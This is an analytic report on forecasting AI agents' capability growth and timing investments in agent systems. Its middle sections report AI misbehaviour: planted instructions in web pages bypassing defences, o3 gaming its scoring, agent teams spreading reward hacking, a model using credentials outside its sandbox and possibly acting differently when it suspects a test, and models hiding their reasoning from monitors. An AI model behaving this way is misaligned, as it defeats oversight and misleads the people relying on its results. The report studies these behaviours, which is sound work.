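METR has seen similar weaknesses in its own tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on tasks whose results can be verified.

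METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its November tests useful. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These findings are consistent only if the bar is lower than actual usefulness. If so, the models' judgement has improved in a year, though two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a rate. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the tests, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

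*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement in a form that is easier to score. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one that experts preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

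This test is too small to show that judgement has become worse. With 92 pairs, the 95% margin of error around a score of 60% is about ten points, so August's best model may have been little better than guessing. The newer models could be equally good and have scored lower by chance. But GPT-6.2 Astra is far better than the models of early 2026 at programming and mathematics. If choosing research projects depended on the same abilities, its advantage should have been visible even in a small test.

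### Guessing

Models also still guess when they cannot answer a question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that never declines to answer has a rate of 100%, even if it gets most questions right.

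Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. The models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of the spread, but hardly a 15-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates.

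A lower rate of guessing does not always mean fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gives wrong answers to 5.9% of all questions and the second to 6.6%. The first is more useful if someone checks its answers, but a company that acts on answers without checking them might prefer the second, because it gives a warning nearly nine times out of ten when it can't answer correctly.

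### Planted instructions

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may find instructions there that its user never gave. Someone might hide an instruction on a supplier's web page for agents to forward confidential documents. The model receives its user's request and the page as one stream of text, so nothing in the input reliably marks which instructions it should follow.

Developers have trained models to ignore such instructions and built filters to catch them, and many of these defences do well in tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences against planted instructions and related attacks. Most had let through almost no attacks in their original tests, but those tests used fixed attacks, which a real attacker would abandon after a few failures. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past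 most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The results are from 2025, and newer models may resist attacks much better. Yet even a large improvement may give little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 99% success rate, though respectable for filing invoices, is therefore poor protection when strangers can write to the agent as often as they like.

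### Failures that grow with capability

An agent can exploit a scoring rule only if it is capable enough to find a flaw in it. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to game the scoring in about 30% of its runs on the machine-learning research tasks of RE-Bench, but in under 1% of its runs on the HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, agents could see the code that calculated their scores. A weaker model with the same access would have been less able to exploit it.

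Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An organisation could therefore test a single agent, see no cheating, and still find that a team of identical agents cheats.

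Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in their research projects, where the agents even dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The projects had no automatically calculated score, so there was little to game. However, some of the collaborators thought the agents came close to gaming when they settled early for a negative result.

Developers can sometimes reverse this kind of growth. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said that it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so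 it may behave differently when it does not suspect one.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that leading models are becoming harder to oversee. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. An organisation that catches an agent's mistakes by reading its reasoning should therefore expect to catch a smaller share of them as models improve.

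*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence that some failures grow as models improve. Agents in the study could try out actions in a simulation before taking them. In the games and robot tasks, the simulation was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Most models did slightly worse with the simulation than without it, though the GPT-5 family did not. Larger models may have used it less because they needed less help, and comparing large and small models from 2024 and 2025 does not show how use changes from year to year. But the study is a reason not to assume that a better model will make better use of every safeguard.

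### Which explanations predict anything

Ord explained failures on long tasks as the result of compounding errors. This explanation predicts the right direction, but the measured ratios and Zhao's experiments contradict its exact numbers. It is most dependable as an estimate of the minimum time needed to reach higher reliability. If horizons at different success rates all keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent that succeeds half the time is unlikely to reach 99% on the same work in much less than 22 months. A developer could shorten that time by training specifically for reliability, as could a customer by choosing the tasks on which the agent already never fails.

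The usual explanation for agents' poor judgement is that developers cannot train a model on work whose quality takes months to establish. The contrast in METR's results between verifiable tasks and other tasks fits this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because agents now complete 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index even though people have to grade them by hand. Still, a client can tell within an hour whether a floor plan is acceptable, while researchers may need a year to find out whether an idea was good.

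If slow feedback is the cause, judgement should improve soon after someone builds an automatic judge that experts trust. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. On TASTE, where a judge has to tell better proposals from worse ones, models do little better than chance. A planner can watch for a clear rise in scores on tests like TASTE. This would be an earlier warning than a successful AI-written paper, because developers could use a good judge to train paper-writing agents.

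The explanation for guessing makes the most precise prediction. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. On this account, how often a model guesses depends on what its developer rewarded, so the rate could fall or rise sharply with a single release. The gap between 4% and 59% among models from the same two months fits this well. A customer whose main obstacle is guessing can switch models now, and should repeat the test at every upgrade.

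Because attackers adapt, a trend line can't forecast how often planted instructions will succeed. A falling rate of successful attacks may only mean that the attacks in the test are out of date. Attackers' adaptation is no guide to when the problem will be solved, but it is a reason to expect that defences will keep looking better in their developers' tests than in use. Until a defence holds up against attackers who know how it works, plans should assume that some planted instructions will get through.

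## How far off are forecasts that assume no change, or that extend the trend?

The no-change forecast goes wrong as fast as agents improve. If the best agents have a 50% time horizon of *h* today and it doubles every *D* months, then after *H* months it will be

*h* × 2^(*H*/*D*)

The no-change forecast is still *h*, so it is too short by a factor of 2^(*H*/*D*).

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
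|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 24 | 11 | 48 | 102 |

Most managers care less about time horizons than about how often an agent will complete a particular kind of task. On METR's success curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by exp(β), and β was about 0.56 for GPT-5. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 1.71 times in a year, which multiplies the odds by exp(0.56 × 1.71), or 2.6. If agents complete a task 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25. A year later the odds would be 0.65, a success rate of about 40%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months instead, the odds would grow 6.5-fold in a year and the success rate would reach 62%.

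| Success rate today | A year later, doubling every 7 months | A year later, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 50% | 72% | 87% |
| 80% | 91% | 96% |

The no-change forecast is furthest off for tasks that agents complete about a third of the time. For a task with a 5% success rate, a forecast that agents will usually fail will probably hold for another year, since they would still fail at least three times out of four. The results also depend on the slope, β. With a slope of 0.4, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, a year of fast growth raises a 20% success rate to 49% instead of 62%. These figures are averages, so agents may still fail a particular task next year that they always fail today.

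Extending the trend can be just as wrong. Suppose a company plans on a doubling time of 3.6 months, but the doubling time returns to seven months. After a year, the company expects a horizon ten times today's and gets one 3.3 times today's, a threefold overestimate. On a task it expected agents to complete 62% of the time, they succeed 40% of the time. The horizon reaches ten times today's after 23 months instead of 12.

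Over one year with a seven-month doubling time, the no-change forecast is 1.71 doublings too low and the trend forecast is 1.62 too high. The errors are equal at a doubling time of 7.2 months, twice the current one, so assuming no change is the better choice only if growth drops below half its present pace. A planner who can't judge whether it will could forecast growth at half the present pace. Over one year, that forecast is wrong by at most a factor of 3.2 if growth ends up anywhere between zero and its present pace, whereas the no-change and trend forecasts could each be wrong by a factor of ten. If growth speeds up, the half-pace forecast will be wrong by more than a factor of 3.2.

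### How errors widen with distance

Progress is uneven even when its average rate stays the same. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much this matters using cost records for 53 technologies. They repeatedly cut off a record at some past date, extended the trend from the few years before it, and compared the forecast with what followed. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes in each period by a constant amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and the forecaster estimated the trend from *m* periods, a forecast τ periods ahead has a typical error of

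*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data.

The same formula can describe time horizons. The table below is in quarters and is based on three years of data (*m* = 12) and shocks of half a doubling per quarter. The shock size is a guess, though not an extreme one for a series in which the record rose from about five hours to about 12 in under three months.

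| Distance of forecast | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 24 months | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 36 months | 2.4 | 5.5 |

Roughly one outcome in three would differ from the forecast by more than these factors. Farmer and Lafond also found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, which widens the errors further. They kept only technologies whose costs had clearly been falling, so their sample omits technologies that stalled early. The formula therefore estimates reasonably well how far outcomes will stray from a trend that continues, but it can't be used to judge whether the trend will continue.

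### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that agents would reach on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend of a little under two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

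METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. The table compares that result with Cotra's forecasts and with three mechanical forecasts. The mechanical forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5's result of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 and run for a year.

| Forecast | 50% horizon | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 7.5 times too short |
| Doubling every 7 months | 17.5 hours | 2.3 times too short |
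| Cotra's median, January | 24 hours | 1.7 times too short |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 37 hours | Nearly right |
| Cotra's guess, March | Over 100 hours | At least 2.5 times too long |

Cotra was forecasting for 31 December, so the comparison is slightly unfair. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until then, it will reach about 52 hours. Cotra's January median would then be too short by a factor of 2.2, and her March guess too long by a factor of at least 1.9. METR's measurement could be off by that much.

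Cotra based the March revision on more than a single data point. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and agents had written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But the estimate of 12 hours was extremely noisy. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that with one task more or fewer, the model's first published result of 14.5 hours might have been eight or 20. Ignoring the new measurement and extending METR's January trend would have produced a better forecast than either of Cotra's.

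Lee erred the other way, assuming in April that the doubling time was six or seven months and expecting week-long tasks some time in 2027. A reader of METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) would have made the same error. In July 2025, it gave the doubling time as seven months, possibly down to four in 2024. The best agents could then manage two-hour tasks, so the slower rate gives about ten hours by November 2026 and the faster one gives 32. All these forecasts were much more accurate than the assumption of no change. But they all concern one series in a period when it grew quickly, so they can't show how accurate trend forecasts are when growth slows.

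### Panels of forecasters, and a famous scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, and 80 subject experts. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

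When the institute scored the tournament in 2025, the pattern also held for three AI benchmarks. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. One wave of better models settled all four questions, so this is more like one large miss than four. The participants had expected green hydrogen to be cheaper, and plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to be more widespread, than they turned out to be, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

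In a later study of biological risk by the institute, most experts predicted that AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030. Testing then showed that OpenAI's o3 had probably already done so when they made their forecasts. A no-change forecast is especially poor when it starts from last year's agents. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, but most of its questions concern 2027, 2030 or later years.

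AI models are not an obvious substitute for a panel. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models did about as well as chance at predicting whether a described advance would happen, and always answering "no" would have beaten them. They also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. This second finding is weaker than it looks because the date questions covered only advances that had already happened, so any forecaster who allowed for long delays would appear to underestimate the pace of progress. Collections of failed predictions about AI have the same problem when they include only predictions about things AI has since done.

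Forecasts of fast progress have failed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley, replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the score was about 75%, up from roughly 64% when the scenario came out. That is about half the predicted gain. The scenario's fastest curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6's was still little more than one hour. That month, the project graded its own predictions and judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

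A more cautious forecaster, ryan_greenblatt (2025), recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* also having found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Agents passed eight hours about half a year later.

By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was surprised in the other direction, by progress faster than it had forecast. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the boldest of the project's forecasts had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect AI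 that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In February, by contrast, a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, had put the automation of 99% of AI research at around 2032. So people who had studied the question closely disagreed by about five years, and some of them changed their forecasts substantially within three months.

### Self-driving cars

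People who warn against trusting rapid early progress usually cite self-driving cars. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience the company's cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin spoke. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

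Lee reports winning a bet about autonomous vehicles, made with a friend, Ryan Avent, in 2010 and due in March 2026. The result shows only whether the bet's condition had been met by the due date, and by then Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the service provides more than half a million rides a week. According to Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

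So the early failures went away on city streets and in mapped areas, but later than the developers had promised. Much of the delay came from rare situations. At half a million rides a week, a fleet that completed 99% of its trips would leave 5,000 passengers stranded or worse each week. The cars still fail in rare situations. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

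A forecaster who saw a car drive itself through an ordinary journey in 2012 would have been right that the ability existed, but would have underestimated the years of work needed to turn a demonstration into a service. Agents that handle customers' orders unattended face much the same gap. The gap matters far less when a person reads every draft before anyone uses it, so the slow arrival of self-driving cars is a poor reason to doubt rapid progress in supervised work.

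### Why people underestimate compounding growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, showed people an imaginary pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right value. People made the same error with graphs as with numbers. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did daily experience with things that grow.

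People's answers fitted a pattern in which they used too low a growth rate, then multiplied the result by a constant to compensate. This can be roughly right for the next value in the series, but it is badly wrong further on. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported three years later that showing people more of the series did not improve their answers.

If agents' horizon has just gone from four hours to eight in 3.6 months, someone making this mistake adds another four hours every 3.6 months and expects 21 hours in a year. Continued doubling would give 80 hours. Forecasters can avoid the mistake by counting doublings on paper instead of picturing the result.

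The bias explains less of the forecasting record than people tend to claim. Cotra calculated the trend explicitly, and her January forecast was still too low because she assumed too slow a rate. Superforecasters also understand compounding. Laboratory participants could assume that the series would continue, but a planner has to judge whether it will, and correct arithmetic can't settle that.

### What could slow the growth

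Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the attempts that succeed shape its later behaviour. Around 2024 they began to use much more computing power for it, which is a common explanation for the steeper trend since then. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power for training, a developer can increase it tenfold and then tenfold again. By then it uses as much computing power as all of training did originally. After that, it can grow no faster than the total computing power for training. If the explanation is right, progress might then return to roughly the seven-month rate.

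This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when a slowdown would begin. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of one, although a line fitted through several years of models would be slow to show a slowdown that had already begun. Developers may also find ways to get more from the same computing power.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, nostalgebraist (2024) also attributes Anthropic's recent acceleration to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry has not sped up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents helping with research, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. On this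 reading, Anthropic's speedup may be the same change, a year later.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, well before the break in its trend. But Anthropic may not have trained such models on a large scale until later. If nostalgebraist is right, planners should expect the current pace to last for a while but not to keep rising.

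### What could speed it up

METR attributed the acceleration at Anthropic mainly to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR considered a pace of 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025 plausible, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the bottom of METR's range is not very surprising.

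Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. Some of the points probably come from the same underlying model at different stages, so the plot has fewer independent observations than points.

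A small experiment gives more direct evidence that better models speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task, with success measured by how fast the script ran, so it is weak evidence about work that depends on research judgement.

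Whether such gains compound depends on a loop that *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If each turn of the loop yields a larger gain than the last, progress accelerates without any extra computing power. Davidson thinks recent events strengthen the case for the first stage a lot and for the second only a little. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit from the start, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

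OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, looked at first like a much bigger break in trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability given to the correct next word used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

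One undramatic explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with a model that one of its leaders described as two years of research arriving at once. A company catching up in this way will improve very quickly and then slow down. The measure also doesn't cover everything that makes an agent useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

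Capability indices show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). It would be rash to shorten a planning estimate because of the break until it also appears in completed tasks.

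The time horizon could also grow faster even if the pace of research stays the same. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, while a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

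If AI assistance halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in a year, and agents' success rate on a kind of task they now complete 20% of the time would rise to 91%. It would rise to 62% with a doubling time of 3.6 months and to 40% with one of seven months. After only three months, the success rates would be 39%, 29% and 24%, respectively. Uncertainty about the doubling time therefore matters much less in a plan for the next quarter than in a plan for the next year.

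## When should an organisation build before agents are good enough?

Software, procedures and training take months to prepare, so an organisation that waits until agents can do a job will start using them late. If it prepares too soon, it pays for a system it can't use yet. It has to choose when to finish preparing without knowing when agents will be good enough.

### The timing rule

Let *h* be the monthly cost of having the system ready before agents can do the job, including licences, maintenance and replacing parts that new models make obsolete. Let *c* be the monthly cost of being late, which is mainly the savings or sales the organisation loses when agents are capable but its system is unfinished. The cost of building the system doesn't affect the choice of when to build if it stays the same over time.

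Suppose a company considers finishing one month later. If agents are not yet good enough, the delay saves *h*. If they are, the delay costs *c*. When the probability that the capability has arrived is *F*, the delay saves (1 − *F*)*h* on average and costs *Fc*. Delay pays until the two are equal:

(1 − *F*)*h* = *Fc*, so *F* = *h*/(*h* + *c*)

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If standing ready costs $10,000 a month and being late costs $40,000 a month, *F* is 10/50, or 20%. The company should aim for the 20th percentile of the arrival date, which is the date by which it thinks there is a 20% chance that agents can do the job. It will then be ready too early four times out of five, because being late costs more than being early.

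Cotra's January 2026 forecast provides a small test. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the longest time horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. A company that needed agents with a 40-hour time horizon, and for which being late cost four times as much as being ready early, would have aimed to finish building by 31 December. METR measured about 40 hours in November, so the company would have been about six weeks late. Extending the growth rate implied by Cotra's median forecast gives a date of late April 2027, so aiming for the median would have made the company about five months late. This is only one case, from a year of fast growth, when any rule that favours finishing early would look good.

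### A worked example

Suppose a job needs a time horizon eight times as long as today's best agents have on the company's own work, which is three doublings. Agents would reach it in about 11 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November. They would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. If the system takes nine months to build, work should start in about two months in the fast case and in 12 months in the slow one.

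If these were the only possibilities, a company would do better to finish at 11 months than at 21 whenever the chance of fast growth exceeded *h*/(*h* + *c*). Finishing at 11 months wastes ten months of standing costs if growth is slow, while finishing at 21 makes the company ten months late if growth is fast. With the costs above, it should start in two months even if it thinks fast growth has only a 25% chance.

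A more realistic forecast also allows for dates between 11 and 21 months, and for earlier and later ones. The table below treats those two figures as the 20th and 80th percentiles of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 15 months.

| Cost of lateness divided by cost of readiness | Percentile to aim for | Finish in | Start building in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 80th | 21 months | 12 months |
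| 1 | 50th | 15 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 20th | 11 months | 2 months |
| 9 | 10th | 9 months | Now |
| 19 | 5th | 8 months | A month ago |

A company needs only rough estimates of what being early or late would cost, because the expected cost of bad timing grows quickly only when it errs towards the more expensive side, which here is being late. If each month of being ready early costs $10,000 and each month of being late costs $40,000, the expected cost is about $75,000 if the company starts in two months and $80,000 if it starts today. It rises to $107,000 if the company aims for the median, and to $245,000 if it plans on the slow trend alone.

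The three doublings may not be equally hard, since Nguyen and Fithian found that agents cross some stretches of the scale much more easily than others. This is a reason to widen the range of dates, and when being late is worse than being early, a wider range means starting earlier. If the spread of the curve doubled while the median stayed at 15 months, the 20th percentile would fall from 11 months to less than eight, and a company with a nine-month lead time would already be behind.

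### Higher reliability, and capabilities that never arrive

The example assumes that succeeding half the time is enough, which may be true when employees check each result. The horizons tdo recorded for GPT-5 at 50% and 80% success are about two and a half doublings apart, so if the job needs 80% success, agents have five and a half doublings to go. For 99%, the slope of GPT-5's success curve implies about eleven.

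| Success rate needed | Doublings | Agents ready (doubling every 3.6 or 7 months) | Start a nine-month build in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 11 or 21 months | 2 or 12 months |
| 80% | 5.5 | 20 or 38 months | 11 or 29 months |
| 99% | 11.1 | 40 or 78 months | 31 or 69 months |

All these dates assume that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. If Naam is right that the 80% horizon is growing much more slowly in real work, even the later dates in the lower rows are too early. A company that wants unattended agents is better off dividing the project. It can soon start building what staff need to check agents' drafts, and wait a year or more to build anything that is useful only once nobody checks them.

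The capability may also never arrive, or arrive after the company has stopped needing it. Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that agents will ever do the job. It should still finish building when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches 20%, but that is now the 29th percentile of possible arrival dates if the capability does arrive (0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29). In the example, the finishing date moves from 11 months to 12. At a 50% chance it moves to nearly 14 months, and at 20% or less the company should not build at all.

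By this calculation, moderate doubt about whether agents will ever be able to do a job should delay building only slightly. But the calculation leaves out the money spent on building, which is wasted if they never can.

### The case for waiting

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat a chance to invest as an option that a company can use now or keep for later. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now yields an expected profit of $600. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $773 in today's money. Waiting forgoes a year's sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

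Waiting is valuable here because the company can't recover its money once it has built the factory, and because it learns something important during the year's delay. Both conditions can apply to agents. Suppose that the company's system costs $300,000 to build, and that the company will learn from the next model, due in three months, whether agents are on course to do the job. If the chance that they are is 50%, waiting saves an expected $150,000 in wasted spending and costs at most $60,000 through lateness. If the chance is 90%, waiting saves $30,000 and costs up to $108,000. The break-even chance is about 71%.

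Few releases are that informative, and a less informative one justifies less delay. Still, the example shows why the two approaches don't contradict each other. An organisation that is unsure *when* agents will be good enough has reason to start early if being late would be expensive. If it is unsure *whether* they will be good enough, it has reason to wait, provided that evidence will come soon and it couldn't recover most of the cost. A company can often get some of the benefits of both approaches by starting with a cheap part of the work and postponing the expensive commitments until it has tested the next model.

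Waiting can also make the work itself quicker. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), asked when astronomers should put off a long calculation until faster computers were on sale. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take *N* months on today's computer, begun after a wait of *s* months, finishes after

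*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months. Waiting one more month makes the new computer about 3.9% faster. This saves more than a month only if the remaining calculation is longer than 18/ln 2, or 26 months, so anything shorter should start at once. The best wait for a longer calculation is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months. For one of 41.2 months, the astronomers should wait a year, buy a computer and run it for 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than if they had started immediately. (Their paper, according to its own footnote, took two days to write.)

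The same reasoning gives little support for delaying agent infrastructure. In METR's pilot on a fixed research task, people worked 1.8 times as fast with one model as with another released four months earlier. If all building work sped up at that rate, its speed would double every 4.7 months, and the shortest project worth delaying would fall from 26 months to 6.8. A company with a nine-month build would then do best to wait about two months, but it would finish only nine days sooner than if it had started immediately. Even this gain is doubtful, because programmers can switch to a better model partway through, while the astronomers had to keep using the computer they had bought.

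AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model. In an early analysis, Epoch AI calculated that a training run should last at most about three and a half years if only hardware were improving, but about nine months if budgets were growing too. A later estimate of 8.6 months accounted for progress in hardware and software but not for growing budgets, because a developer can probably add new chips during a run. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that most of the proposed limits were consistent with the length of past runs, but that the data did not support the theory behind them. That theory describes a sensible way to choose a starting date, but developers seem to choose in some other way.

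*Simulations* (2012) repeats the astronomers' calculation for scientists who run computer models, and adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Anyone who delays work because tools are improving relies on a trend forecast as much as someone who builds early.

If each month's delay reduces the building cost by *b*, the company should instead finish when *F* equals (*h* + *b*)/(*h* + *c*). For a $300,000 system that becomes 2% cheaper every month, *b* is about $6,000, which raises the target for *F* from 20% to 32% and delays the start by less than two months.

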